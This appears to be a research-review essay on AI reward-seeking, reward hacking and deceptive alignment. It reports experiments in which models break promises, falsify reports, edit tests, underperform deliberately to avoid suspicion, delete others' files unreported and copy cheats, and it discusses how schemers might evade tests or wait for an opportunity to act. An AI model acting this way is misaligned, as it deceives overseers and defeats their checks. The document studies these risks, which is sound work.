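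| Number of tasks | Final share of attempts that reason about reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 13 | 54% |
| 30 | 98% |

On a single task, the local habit catches up before reward-seeking spreads far. With 30 tasks, reward-seeking gets almost four times as much reinforcement on each task in the same period. Meinke simulated more complicated versions with up to 10,000 varied tasks. The rarer reasoning about reward was at the start, the more tasks it needed to dominate, and each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplied the number needed by roughly the same factor. Variety favoured reward-seeking as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than the local skills.

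Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij, Meinke and five others, December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers verified it across several training set-ups. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. The fixed budget strengthens the argument because adding tasks leaves less practice for each task-specific skill. A million attempts spread over 10 tasks give 100,000 attempts per task, but over 10,000 tasks they give only 100. All million attempts can train a general strategy in either case.

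Even if the framework accounts for changes in traits, this prediction could be wrong. It also requires that reward-seeking transfers well and that knowledge of the grader keeps increasing reward, which could be true of some training runs and not others. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 from one training run sided more with the grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3.

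Meinke doubts that anyone could test every assumption by studying existing training runs, and instead proposes experiments on small models. Researchers would teach a model to reason about reward on some tasks and make sure the reasoning improved its score. They would then train it on one task at a time and on many together, and check whether reward-seeking could start out rarer and still prevail when there were more tasks.

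Redwood Research points out that varied training might favour either schemers, which seek reward as a means to a deeper aim (instrumental reward-seeking), or models that seek reward for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking), because both have one goal that applies everywhere. But a schemer also needs some reasoning that makes it stop seeking reward when this no longer serves its deeper aim, and that reasoning may disappear if it never has any effect during training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from Apollo Research, similarly suggests that terminal reward-seeking probably describes current models better. Instrumental reward-seekers could be harder to correct, because further training might change what they believe about graders without changing what they want.

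### Objections

Skills other than reward-seeking also transfer between tasks. One commenter on Meinke's essay mentions arithmetic, which is useful on many tasks and has nothing to do with graders. A habit of reading instructions carefully would also help almost everywhere. If the local skills in the example transferred as well as reward-seeking does, they would close the gap faster by the same factor that reward-seeking spread faster, and the final share would be 8% however many tasks there were.

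An AI may also use different strategies on different tasks. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to match problems to strategies from its earlier training data. An AI could therefore reason about the grader on programming exercises with hidden tests and just answer the question on other tasks.

Thinking about the grader makes reasoning longer, which some developers penalize. Meinke's model leaves this out. Suppose it lowers the score by 0.05 points per attempt. In the single-task example, reward-seeking would then start to decline after about 13 time units, when local skill had come within 0.05 points of it, and would eventually disappear. Limits on an AI's capacity could instead favour reward-seeking, because one strategy that works everywhere may take less capacity to learn than thousands of separate habits.

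The two kinds of attempt also share skills. A model that works out what the tests check still has to write the program, and it gets better at programming whether or not it thinks about tests. Meinke assumes no such sharing, but notes that if local practice also improved the reward-seeking attempts, reward-seeking would win more easily. Local skill would have trouble catching up because each improvement in it would improve reward-seeking too. The commenter who raised the issue of extra reasoning has the opposite intuition. If reward-seeking gets most of its success from local skill, training may gain more by improving that skill further than by adding reasoning about the grader. Which of them is right depends on how much an AI can still gain from knowing its grader once it does the task well.

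Better graders could reduce that gain. Suppose a model that tries to follow instructions succeeds 90% of the time where the grader is sound and 30% of the time where it is flawed, while a reward-seeker succeeds 90% of the time everywhere. If 5% of tasks have flawed graders, the average gap in success rate is only 0.03, and reward-seeking takes about 153 time units to grow from 1% to 50%. If no grader is flawed, the gap is zero, and even a slight loss of reward from thinking about the grader would lead training to favour the model that tries to follow instructions.

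Graders that judge more than the final result might come closer to this. OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for human welfare to a broader reinforcement learning programme, and the model improved on dozens of other evaluations, including tests for reward hacking and deception. This is encouraging, though a model that had learned what evaluators like to see could also improve on many of them. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, advises humility about predicting how such training affects a model's motives, as opposed to its actions.

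A more elaborate grader can also give a model more preferences to work out. A program that checks a number leaves little to guess, but an AI judge with a long rubric may have many preferences. One commenter suggests rewarding models for staying on task and not reasoning about the grader. If developers did this by penalizing written reasoning about the grader, they would also reward the model for seeking their approval without writing that down.

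## What experiments show about AI models and their graders

A model may act on its beliefs about its grader without mentioning the grader in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues therefore measured reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed.

The researchers trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages that presented the grader's preference as fact. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on it, so a model could not learn the behaviour by imitation. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model may treat such a statement as false or recognize it as a test. When they tried stating it in the prompt, one model sided with users because it predicted that graders would reward that.

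### Why two copies get opposite beliefs

If a model starts using single quotation marks in code after learning that its grader prefers them, it may be seeking reward, or it may assume that users like whatever graders like. Højmark and colleagues ran into this ambiguity in early trials. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law preferred a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

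Their solution was to set the grader against someone else and train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader wants single quotation marks and the developer wants double ones, and the other learns the reverse. Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as

gap = rate(grader wants single, developer wants double) − rate(grader wants double, developer wants single)

where each rate is how often that copy uses single quotation marks. If the copies use them 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the developer has a negative gap, and a model that ignores both has a gap of zero.

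A model that almost always uses one style can't show a large gap, so the researchers also measured changes in log-odds. A rise from 95% to 99% is only four percentage points, but in log-odds it equals a rise from 50% to 84%.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader. Changes between versions of a model are therefore better evidence than the size of any single gap.

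### Promises that depend on the grader

The main experiment used four checkpoints of o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earlier checkpoints to the later ones, though the growth was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

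The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, a model can finish its programming task only by using a certain editing tool. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
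|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did with the first set of beliefs, as would be expected if it already assumed that graders reward finished work. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set than before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify reports to a regulator, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one late.

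Redwood Research supplied two more models, which had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. For one coding style, the average gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a fixed habit of doing so would not explain the larger gaps.

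The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. None of the checkpoints had been through safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked. Finding no gap in a new model could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't change its beliefs. Vigji's failure to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 is therefore hard to interpret. More capable models might also notice that someone has implanted a belief and hide their reaction to it.

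*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test, in which the prompt gives an instruction and hints that breaking it will earn a reward. A late checkpoint from capabilities training followed the hint more often than an early one or the released o3, even when it had to decode the hint from an obscure programming language. It ignored the hint when the reward was relabeled a "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just obeying any hint. When warned that people would review its reasoning, it still followed the hint in some answers, and in some of these it decided that the warning was a bluff.

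The released model's lower rate suggests that safety training removed or concealed some of this behaviour. Commenters also disagreed about the motive. One argued that a scheming model would avoid such an obvious exploit because it would give the model away. Someone replied that a model might expect its developers to do nothing drastic about misbehaviour in a toy test, in which case getting caught would do it little harm.

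### Reasoning about graders, before and after release

Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured how often o3 wrote about grading or oversight during the training that came before its safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which it said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. On tests of engineering skill this share stayed at zero, but metagaming in general, meaning any writing about grading or oversight, increased on both kinds of test.

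In a test about falsifying records, metagaming became more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives mattered more than length. In one test, the model was told that a high score would block its release, and in a variant, that a low score would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose.

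Misconduct did not generally rise as the model learned to think more about its graders. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, the rate of misconduct went up and down with no significant net change. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no case of the model taking on a malicious persona, as some models do after training on harmful material.

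The table compares the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI deployed.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, deployed model | Misconduct, late checkpoint | Misconduct, deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Doing badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

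Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the first row shows a real success, because two different changes could have lowered both figures. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about oversight while still taking it into account. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that models do some of this thinking without writing it down. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

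Written metagaming is rare in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex inside OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and keeps its test material private so that developers can't train on it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't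 report it.

The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. Faisal reports that the seven lowest scores all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Since one company's models differ this much, training a capable agent does not inevitably lead to heavy cheating. But a low score could also mean that a model recognized the scenarios as tests.

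The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside the rules as cheating, and reports that every model tested attempted some. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI used another language model to find the cheating and treats the rates as lower bounds. It found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated.

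The models' own accounts of their cheating were unreliable. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often had not mentioned the cheating. A few reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for the reasons models game the measures used to judge them. They built eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a customer service agent must send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers measure how much more often it leaves out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, the agent can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. In the programming settings, one of the tests accepts only a wrong answer, so a program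 that passes them all must have been written to satisfy the tests instead of to solve the problem. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did worst and two Claude models did best. Many of these models date from 2025, so the ranking is less useful now than the study's comparisons.

The most informative comparison involved four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more training in reasoning. The second model gamed the settings more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. (A 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%.) The average increase was 301% in programming settings and 43% in the others. The extra training may have taught the models to cheat, but it also made them more capable, and some of the earlier models had trouble getting far enough in a task to cheat.

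Simple instructions helped. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't complete, all but Grok 4 invented an answer less than 3% of the time. Telling models not to use a particular exploit made every model use it less often, except one that already rarely used it. Outside an experiment, though, the person giving instructions seldom knows every exploit in advance.

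Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the prompt said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". The agents then moved to a new problem with no earlier work to look at. There, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had been shown no earlier work on the first problem. Cheating rates measured in agents working alone may therefore underestimate the rates in teams.

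None of these figures measures how often AI models cheat in everyday work, because none comes from a representative sample of that work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which an automatic classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the collection leaves out the times when nothing went wrong.

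### When cheating spreads to other misconduct

Training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, tested whether reward hacking has this effect. They taught a model about certain ways to cheat, then trained it where those cheats worked, in programming environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. Once the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to sabotage code, pretend to share its developers' aims and cooperate with people who had harmful goals, none of which the training had directly rewarded.

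Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misconduct in place when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to much other misconduct. How the model understood its cheating therefore seems to matter as much as the cheating itself. A model that earns reward by breaking rules may learn that it is a rule-breaker, but it doesn't learn this if it has permission.

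Later work has found limits to this remedy. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with such permission could still lead to unwanted behaviour. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites another in which documents describing cheating as acceptable did not prevent the spread once a model had learned to cheat.

Cheating on small things can also lead to more cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* presents 8,993 tasks that vary in how much harm a cheat would do. After training on cheats that did only minor harm, a model cheated successfully much more often on other tasks.

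Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on o3 and found none of the misconduct MacDiarmid's team had reported. This is consistent with the earlier results, because o3 had rarely succeeded in cheating during the relevant part of its training and so had earned little reward for it.

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether teaching a model good values first would prevent the problem. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, and then trained it in programming environments that rewarded cheating. Without the constitution, the model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible programming tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat on such tasks, even when part of the later training rewarded them for following it. But they still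 cheated less than the original model on short written tasks that looked nothing like programming, so the early training limited how far the cheating spread.

Its drawback was that monitors caught a smaller share of these models' cheats than of the original model's. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. The models with the constitution had apparently learned its rules well enough to look for ways around them. They preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

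### Habit or pursuit of reward?

Most of the failures users complain about are less dramatic, such as a coding agent saying it has finished when it hasn't, or switching off a test it can't pass. Some researchers and users regard these failures as habits left over from training, because the failures continue even where they earn no reward. A user can tell a model that she dislikes exaggerated claims of success, and the model will agree and then exaggerate again. The same models do good design work that has no obvious score, and they seldom cheat when someone checks on them every few minutes. If they always pursued reward, they should be much harder to work with.

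Others reply that models do adapt to what they think a grader wants, and that Højmark and colleagues observed this. The grader's preferences in those experiments were invented and appeared only in the documents, so the models can't have been repeating whatever had earned reward before. This is strong evidence that some models can pursue reward flexibly. People who favour the habit explanation can accept this, and some do, but they doubt that it explains how models behave in ordinary use. Experiments on short coding tasks with invented beliefs can't show whether it does.

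Daily experience is weak evidence too. A programmer who reviews every step will see less cheating than one who leaves an agent alone overnight with several hundred tests to pass. Either explanation could account for a model ignoring a user's complaint, as with flattery. Helpful behaviour doesn't rule out reward-seeking either, because if developers grade realistic work against a long list of criteria, a model may find it easier to do what the user wants than to guess what each criterion rewards.

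AISI's results suggest that models' cheating is more than a simple habit, but they don't establish that the models were pursuing a grader's approval. Models often tried several kinds of cheating, sometimes within one run, whereas a simple habit would repeat the same trick. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. But a model that wanted only to finish the task would have had the same reason to keep trying.

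Vaid found that most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. This looks more like imitation, since an agent that cared only about acceptance would have little reason to copy it. But nearly all of them copied a cheat marked as accepted, so the label made some difference.

A more direct test would apply the contrastive method to an everyday failure, exaggerated claims of success. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders penalize such claims while users like them, teach a second copy the reverse, and give both a long piece of ordinary work. If only the second copy exaggerated, that would be evidence that the model was pursuing the grader's approval. If both exaggerated equally, habit would be the better explanation, provided that both remembered what they had been taught. Højmark and colleagues suspect that models recall implanted beliefs less reliably in complex settings,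 so the researchers would have to check recall separately.

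## How much of the case for AI catastrophe rests on the adversarial variant

Most of the misconduct in these experiments was minor, and its causes are still in dispute. Researchers who fear that AI could permanently harm humanity rely mainly on two arguments, which Paul Christiano presents as stories in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, AI makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, and they slowly lose control of everything else. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well until nobody can stop them. Only the second argument requires a system that deceives its developers.

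### Getting what we measure

The first argument has four premises:

1. The measures that people can set for AI systems leave out things people value.
2. The harder the systems optimize those measures, the further the results depart from what people value.
3. Once such systems run much of the economy and government, the harm is severe.
4. People don't correct it in time.

Christiano supports the first premise with the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Similarly, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime.

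AI systems learn a good deal that nobody measures. For example, a commenter on Belrose and Pope's (2024) essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out that language models follow instructions in many languages even when their instruction training was in English. But Christiano's claim is about relative progress. If AI makes campaigns ten times better at persuasion but makes voters only twice as good at judging candidates, Bob is easier to mislead than he was before.

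The second premise doesn't always hold. Stricter selection can keep helping when extreme errors are rare, and Carlsmith notes that AI systems only have to behave well with the options and amount of optimization they will actually have. Belrose and Pope describe a case where strong optimization does fail. A hospital's planning system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one it estimates is least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it will find one that exploits the estimator, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope use the example to argue against expecting scheming, because the system arrives at a useless plan rather than a cunning one. It is also a clear case of extremal Goodhart with no adversary, though a hospital would notice the problem within a day.

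Christiano's story has less obvious harms. Companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and investors who want to improve the world have advisers who only persuade them that they are doing so. People do get richer for a while, and well-informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong. The catastrophe is that human intentions gradually stop affecting the future. The systems responsible need not be simple tools. A summary of the responses to Christiano has a section headed *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*.

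AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists an objection to a similar argument. Corporations also pursue goals that conflict with human welfare, so someone needs to explain why they aren't an existential risk. One answer is that corporations still depend on human workers, customers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. That check weakens as machines take over the work and the reasoning. But Christiano admits that people could reasonably disagree about whether AI systems' goals would be much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Anyone who thinks they wouldn't be much worse has reason to reject the third premise.

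As for the fourth, Christiano expects people to cope at first by improving the measures and banning the worst abuses. He expects the economy to later become too complicated to repair by reasoning about it, so people have to use trial and error, which means choosing another measure. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals, and looking prosperous is one of the things the systems optimize for. *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) adds that correcting misaligned systems after release seems to require people at least as powerful as the systems.

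Harm from a faulty measure can go unnoticed even when nobody is hiding it, because using the measure can produce data that seem to confirm it. Manheim mentions software that predicts more crime in areas with many minority residents. Police patrol those areas more heavily and find more crime there, and their records are then fed back into the software as evidence that its predictions were right.

### Harm from many well-behaved systems

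The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a related catastrophe in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies hand more and more of their management to AI, and these companies increasingly trade with one another. Together they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. By the time people are certain of the danger, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

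No system in Critch's story has to deceive anyone. Owners could order their systems to stop, but an owner who did so alone would lose business to the others. The argument therefore depends on how well people can coordinate, and better tests of individual models would do little to improve that. Manheim urges researchers to study failures among several agents because such failures already happen, but accepts arguments that a single dominant AI is a more important source of existential risk.

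The first argument includes some adversarial behavior. In Christiano's story, law enforcement lowers the number of complaints by suppressing them, which is gaming. Manheim and Garrabrant would call it a cobra effect, because the reward created the motive. This gaming makes the fourth premise easier to believe, since people trying to correct the harm would face opposition. But the story doesn't require any agent to pass a test now so that it can behave differently later.

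### The treacherous turn

The second argument does need that. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) worked it out in detail in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, under the name *deceptive alignment*. Its premises are:

1. Training produces a system with long-term aims that its developers did not choose.
2. The system knows it is under test and behaves well to protect those aims.
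3. Tests therefore don't reveal them.
4. The system acts on its aims once it can succeed, and people can't undo the result.

Carlsmith and Christiano both support the first premise by comparing numbers of possible aims. Almost any long-term aim gives a system a reason to do well in training, because its developers will then release it. Far fewer aims would lead a system to do well for the reason its developers intended. Christiano doesn't claim to know how often training would produce a system with an unintended aim. He finds it reassuring that training gradually modifies systems that already do roughly the right thing. But once a system is sophisticated enough, a slightly stronger desire for influence may raise its score as much as a slightly better grasp of its task.

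Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more certain. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a critique, the central thesis of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that anything like today's training methods will produce AIs with preferences very different from people's, and that these AIs, once more powerful than humans, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The critique objects that the book relies on an extended metaphor and offers no theory that data could refute.

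### Counting possible aims

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two numbers with up to four digits. The number of ways to answer all 100 million while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these ways get most of the other sums wrong, but the network still learned to add. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities gives no information about which one training will produce, and they put the probability that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less.

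Another experiment gives them some support. A game-playing agent learned to run right instead of collecting a coin, an aim nobody intended. A commenter on their essay points out that moving the coin in only a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to correct it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answers in the comments that Belrose and Pope were wrong to count every possible pattern of answers equally, because a simple pattern can come from many more programs than a complicated one. Suppose every program is 100 bits long. A rule that takes 40 bits to write leaves 60 bits free, so 2⁶⁰ programs follow it. Only 2⁴⁰ programs follow a rule that takes 60 bits, so the simpler rule is about a million times as common. If we count programs, we should therefore expect networks to learn to add.

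In terms of the same arithmetic, the two sides disagree about whether it takes more bits to specify the aim the developers intended or to specify the extra machinery a schemer needs for deceiving people. Suppose the aim takes h bits and the machinery takes d. A schemer's aim can be anything, so it needs the d bits but not the h bits. There are then 2^(h − d) schemers for each honest system. If h is 20 and d is 10, there are 1,024 schemers for each honest system. If d is 30 instead, there are 1,024 honest systems for each schemer.

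Byrnes argues that d is small for a powerful AI, which must already be able to plan and to deceive. The agent that ran right had neither ability, so the ease of correcting it offers little reassurance about a powerful AI. Carlsmith thinks schemers avoid less of h than they seem to, because they have to understand honesty and human values in detail to fake them. He also guesses that the time a schemer spends on extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler aim. Training also doesn't pick programs at random, so neither count settles the matter.

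*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post from May, compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle in geometry. Someone draws a line at random across a circle that contains an equilateral triangle with its corners on the edge. The chance that the line is longer than the triangle's side is a third if they pick its two ends at random, a quarter if they pick its midpoint at random, and a half by another reasonable method. "At random" has no meaning until someone specifies how the line is chosen, and the post argues that the same is true of choosing an aim at random.

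Unlike Belrose and Pope, its author still grants that counting provides some evidence. One commenter replied that friendly aims would be rare under almost any reasonable way of choosing aims. The author answered that most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it no legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. Whether AIs end up with the aims people want depends on how strongly training selects for those aims, which nobody knows yet.

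In 2023, Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that a model trained by standard methods on long, realistic tasks would do well in training in substantial part so that it could gain power later. He was assuming a model that is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. He says he is "just pulling a number" from his gut. He also thinks developers could lower the risk by using shorter training tasks, or by searching for bad long-term aims before the model understands its situation.

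### When waiting pays

For the second premise, Hubinger and colleagues give a numerical example of the robot that wants to reach B as often as possible while its developers train it to go to A. The robot will make five runs, and the developers will correct it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in either of those, they will change its aim, and it will have reached B just once. If it goes to A both times, it can go to B in the remaining three. Going to A first makes sense only if the robot cares about later runs, knows what its developers are selecting for and expects the corrections to stop.

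Carlsmith doubts that good behaviour would protect a system's aims so reliably, because training keeps adjusting even a model that scores well. Suppose that when the robot goes to A, its aim survives training with probability s. Waiting yields an average of 3s visits to B, which is better than one visit only if s is more than a third. But if the robot expects a thousand later runs and cares about them all equally, s only has to be more than a thousandth. The argument is therefore strongest for systems with very ambitious aims.

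Humans are a possible counterexample. Many people have long-term goals and understand natural selection, but Carlsmith observes that few try to have as many children as possible so that their values have more power later. A system could likewise understand its training and still pursue its goals directly, in which case tests would probably expose it.

Some models can already hide misconduct from a possible check. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks. The report describes a model that got unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This deception is not evidence that the model had any aim beyond the task.

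### What sixty clean tests establish

Suppose a model has a fault that appears in 5% of cases, whether or not anyone is watching. The chance that at least one of n independent tests reveals it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 95% for 60 tests.

Now suppose the model recognizes a test with probability q and suppresses the fault whenever it does. The fault then appears in only 0.05(1 − q) of tests. The last column of the table assumes the developer initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had the fault.

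| Share of tests the model recognizes | Chance that 60 tests reveal the fault | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Probability of the fault after 60 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 59 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 26% | 598 | 7.6% |
| 99% | 3% | 5,990 | 9.7% |
| All | 0% | No number is enough | 10% |

In the bottom row, the model's behaviour in tests no longer indicates its behaviour elsewhere, so the developer has learned nothing from 60 clean results. The model may still misbehave in 5% of real cases.

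Ordinary faults can escape tests too. A program that mishandles orders placed on 29 February will pass every test run in June. But once somebody thinks of trying that date, a single test will reveal the fault, and the fault won't move to another date. By contrast, a system that looks for signs that it is being tested will look for new signs when its developers remove the old ones.

Developers might try to remove every difference between tests and real use. Hubinger and colleagues think this would severely limit what the system could do, since it could never face a new kind of problem. A patient system could also wait for something that no tester can fake. Carlsmith mentions Christiano's example of the factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number that people seemed far from being able to factorize. But such caution has a drawback for the system, because one that treats every doubtful case as a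 test will behave well nearly all the time and may wait forever.

Evidence from inside a model answers the third premise more directly, because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity differed between training environments that were easier and harder to cheat in. When Anthropic's researchers pushed that activity away from the pattern that represented a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A developer who can detect such patterns may be able to tell when a model represents its situation as a test. The developer would then know which clean test results to distrust, though not what the model's aims are.

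### Acting once it can succeed

Christiano expects early failures to be recoverable, such as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. As people depend on more systems, they reach a point where they couldn't recover if many failed at once. That point will probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate.

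Suppose a country depends on 1,000 automated systems and can cope with losing 100. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing in any month, the country loses about ten a month and practically never loses 100. If all of them are waiting for the same opportunity, and it has a 1% chance of arising in any month, the average loss is the same, but the country loses all 1,000 at once, on average after about eight years. A large shock could also cause such a collapse without any scheming, by taking many ordinary systems outside the conditions they were trained for.

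The obvious way to block the fourth premise is to give the system no such opportunity. Carlsmith thinks that even a schemer could do valuable safety research under its developers' control, as long as their security kept up with its abilities. But it might use the time to weaken that security, for example by planting flaws in the company's code or producing safety research that fails in ways that help it. This would be risky for the schemer, because developers who caught it could study it and use it to warn others. Christiano is less hopeful about warnings, because people who deal well with small failures may never see a medium-sized one before one they can't reverse.

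### Whether the label explains more than "deception"

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant calls adversarial Goodhart the mechanism behind a superintelligent AI's treacherous turn. In this account, the measure is good behaviour in training and the goal is good behaviour for ever. Hubinger and colleagues accept the comparison and treat the training process as the principal. This may just be a technical way of saying that the AI lies.

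The label does add the prediction that stricter selection can increase the proportion of schemers. Suppose developers start with 90 honest models and 10 schemers, and each round of review rejects a fifth of the remaining honest models for ordinary mistakes but none of the schemers. Schemers make up 10% of the models at first, 25% after five rounds and 51% after ten. Christiano warns that stricter review can make the problem worse in this way. A lie to a single customer has no such effect. The result depends on schemers passing more often than honest models. If their extra reasoning made them clumsier, review would remove them instead.

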